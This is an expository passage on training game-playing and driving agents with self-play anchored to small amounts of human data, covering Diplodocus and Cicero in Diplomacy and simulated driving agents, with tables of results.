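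The researchers ran a tournament of 200 games in which 62 people took part. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was an agent but not which. Diplodocus-Low trained with players whose weights were 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with weights of 0.01 or 0.1. Each agent played 50 games:

| Agent | Average score with people | Rank among 43 regular players | Average score among other AI agents |
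|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 | 29% |
| Clone-trained agent | 23% | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% | 32 | 13% |

The ranks come from Elo ratings, which adjust for opponents' strength. The standard errors of the scores with people are 3 to 4 points, so either Diplodocus agent's lead over the clone-trained agent could be chance, as the researchers acknowledge. Their lead over DORA is much harder to attribute to chance. Among AI agents, the clone-trained agent was far behind Diplodocus, but with people it scored closer to Diplodocus than to DORA. As in Hanabi, human data clearly helped, but the evidence that an anchor helps more than a cloned partner is weaker.

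Diplodocus still surprised people despite the anchor. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on its successor, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it once moved into an Austrian home center early in a game. Players often take this as an act of war, yet Diplodocus finished in a very strong position. When the anchor's weight is as small as 0.0001, Diplodocus will choose an unusual move for only a slight advantage.

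### Cicero and an online league

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private messages before each turn. The convention they need most is a shared human language, and agents that learn only from one another have no reason to learn English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, therefore trained Cicero on 125,261 recorded games, of which 40,408 contained messages.

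Cicero consists of a language model that writes messages and a planner that chooses moves. The planner's anchor is a clone that predicts moves from the board and the conversation, so a message can change what Cicero expects. In one published example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees to withdraw, Cicero puts the probability that England will do so at 85 percent and pulls back its own fleet. If England answers with hostility, Cicero expects an attack and keeps its armies on the coast. If England agrees only on terms that would leave Cicero exposed, the planner rejects them because it weighs the expected score as well as the anchor.

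Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who didn't know that they were playing an AI. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. The seven scores in a game add up to 100 percent, so an average player gets 14.3 percent. Cicero averaged 25.8 percent, or 1.8 times as much. The researchers stress that this is more than double its opponents' average of 12.4 percent, but that comparison is less fair because Cicero's own high score lowers its opponents' average.

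Diplomacy is partly competitive, so a high score doesn't prove good cooperation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen more games between people and Cicero, with over 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion, and they conclude that it relies on strategy. The league therefore shows that an agent anchored to human play can do well among people in an established community, but not how much of its success came from being a good ally.

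### Driving with thirty minutes of human data

Drivers also depend on conventions, such as which side of the road to use, how much distance to keep and who goes first. A reward for reaching a destination specifies none of them. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tested whether agents could learn them from an anchor. They cloned the driving in 200 nine-second scenes recorded by self-driving cars, 30 minutes in total, and trained agents by self-play in a simulator, using a small anchor weight of 0.06.

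The anchored agents reached their goals 93 percent of the time and collided 3 percent of the time, but this was in the training scenes, with the same policy driving every car. Plain self-play did almost as well there. A harder test used 10,000 new scenes, in which the agent drove one car and the others replayed recorded human driving:

| Agent | Reached the goal | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
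| Clone | 44% | 19% | 14% |
| Self-play | 67% | 7% | 27% |
| Anchored self-play | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| Anchored, trained with replayed cars | 73% | 12% | 11% |

The clone fit its recordings with at least 97 percent accuracy but reached fewer than half its goals because small errors compounded. The anchor nearly halved the self-play agent's collisions. In the training scenes, it also reduced the agent's average distance from the recorded human drivers' positions from 1.32 to 0.54, compared with 0.31 for the clone. The agent trained with replayed cars collided least, but it left the road more often and reached fewer goals.

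Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the experiment with 20 billion steps of self-play, about 63 years of simulated driving. They varied the amount of human data and added a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. These are the results in 10,000 new scenes with replayed traffic:

| Human driving data | Collisions the agent caused | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal safely |
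|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With 30 minutes of data, the agent caused two thirds fewer collisions, and more data hardly reduced them further. Overall success barely changed, because the anchored agents left the road more often. The collisions also became milder. By the published percentages, about 50 of the self-play agent's collisions changed a car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with about one for an anchored agent. Thirty minutes of data also raised the score on a standard measure of realism from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data didn't improve it. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving reached 0.755 but caused collisions in 1.6 percent of scenes.

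The anchored agents drove more slowly, left larger gaps and gave way at intersections. They took 64 steps on average to finish a scene, compared with 38 for self-play agents, which had no incentive to drive slowly.

Thirty minutes is less than the roughly 38 minutes of one player's time per kitchen that each Overcooked clone learned from. The amount of data alone doesn't explain why this was enough. The 1,858 games in the Hanabi challenge contain about 120,000 moves, several times as many decisions as the 30 minutes of driving, yet anchored self-play did poorly with them. This is probably because nearly every second of driving shows how fast people go and where they keep on the road, while many Hanabi conventions apply only in particular positions, which a small collection may contain once or not at all. Anchored self-play also has to learn basic competence from the reward, which works better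 if the reward can teach most of the task without a shared code.

A major limitation of the driving results is that no live drivers took part. Replayed cars can't brake for the agent or react impatiently to it, and some collisions happen because a recorded car hits it from behind. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored agents caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 percent of the time. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested with rule-based cars that do react, but they leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads.
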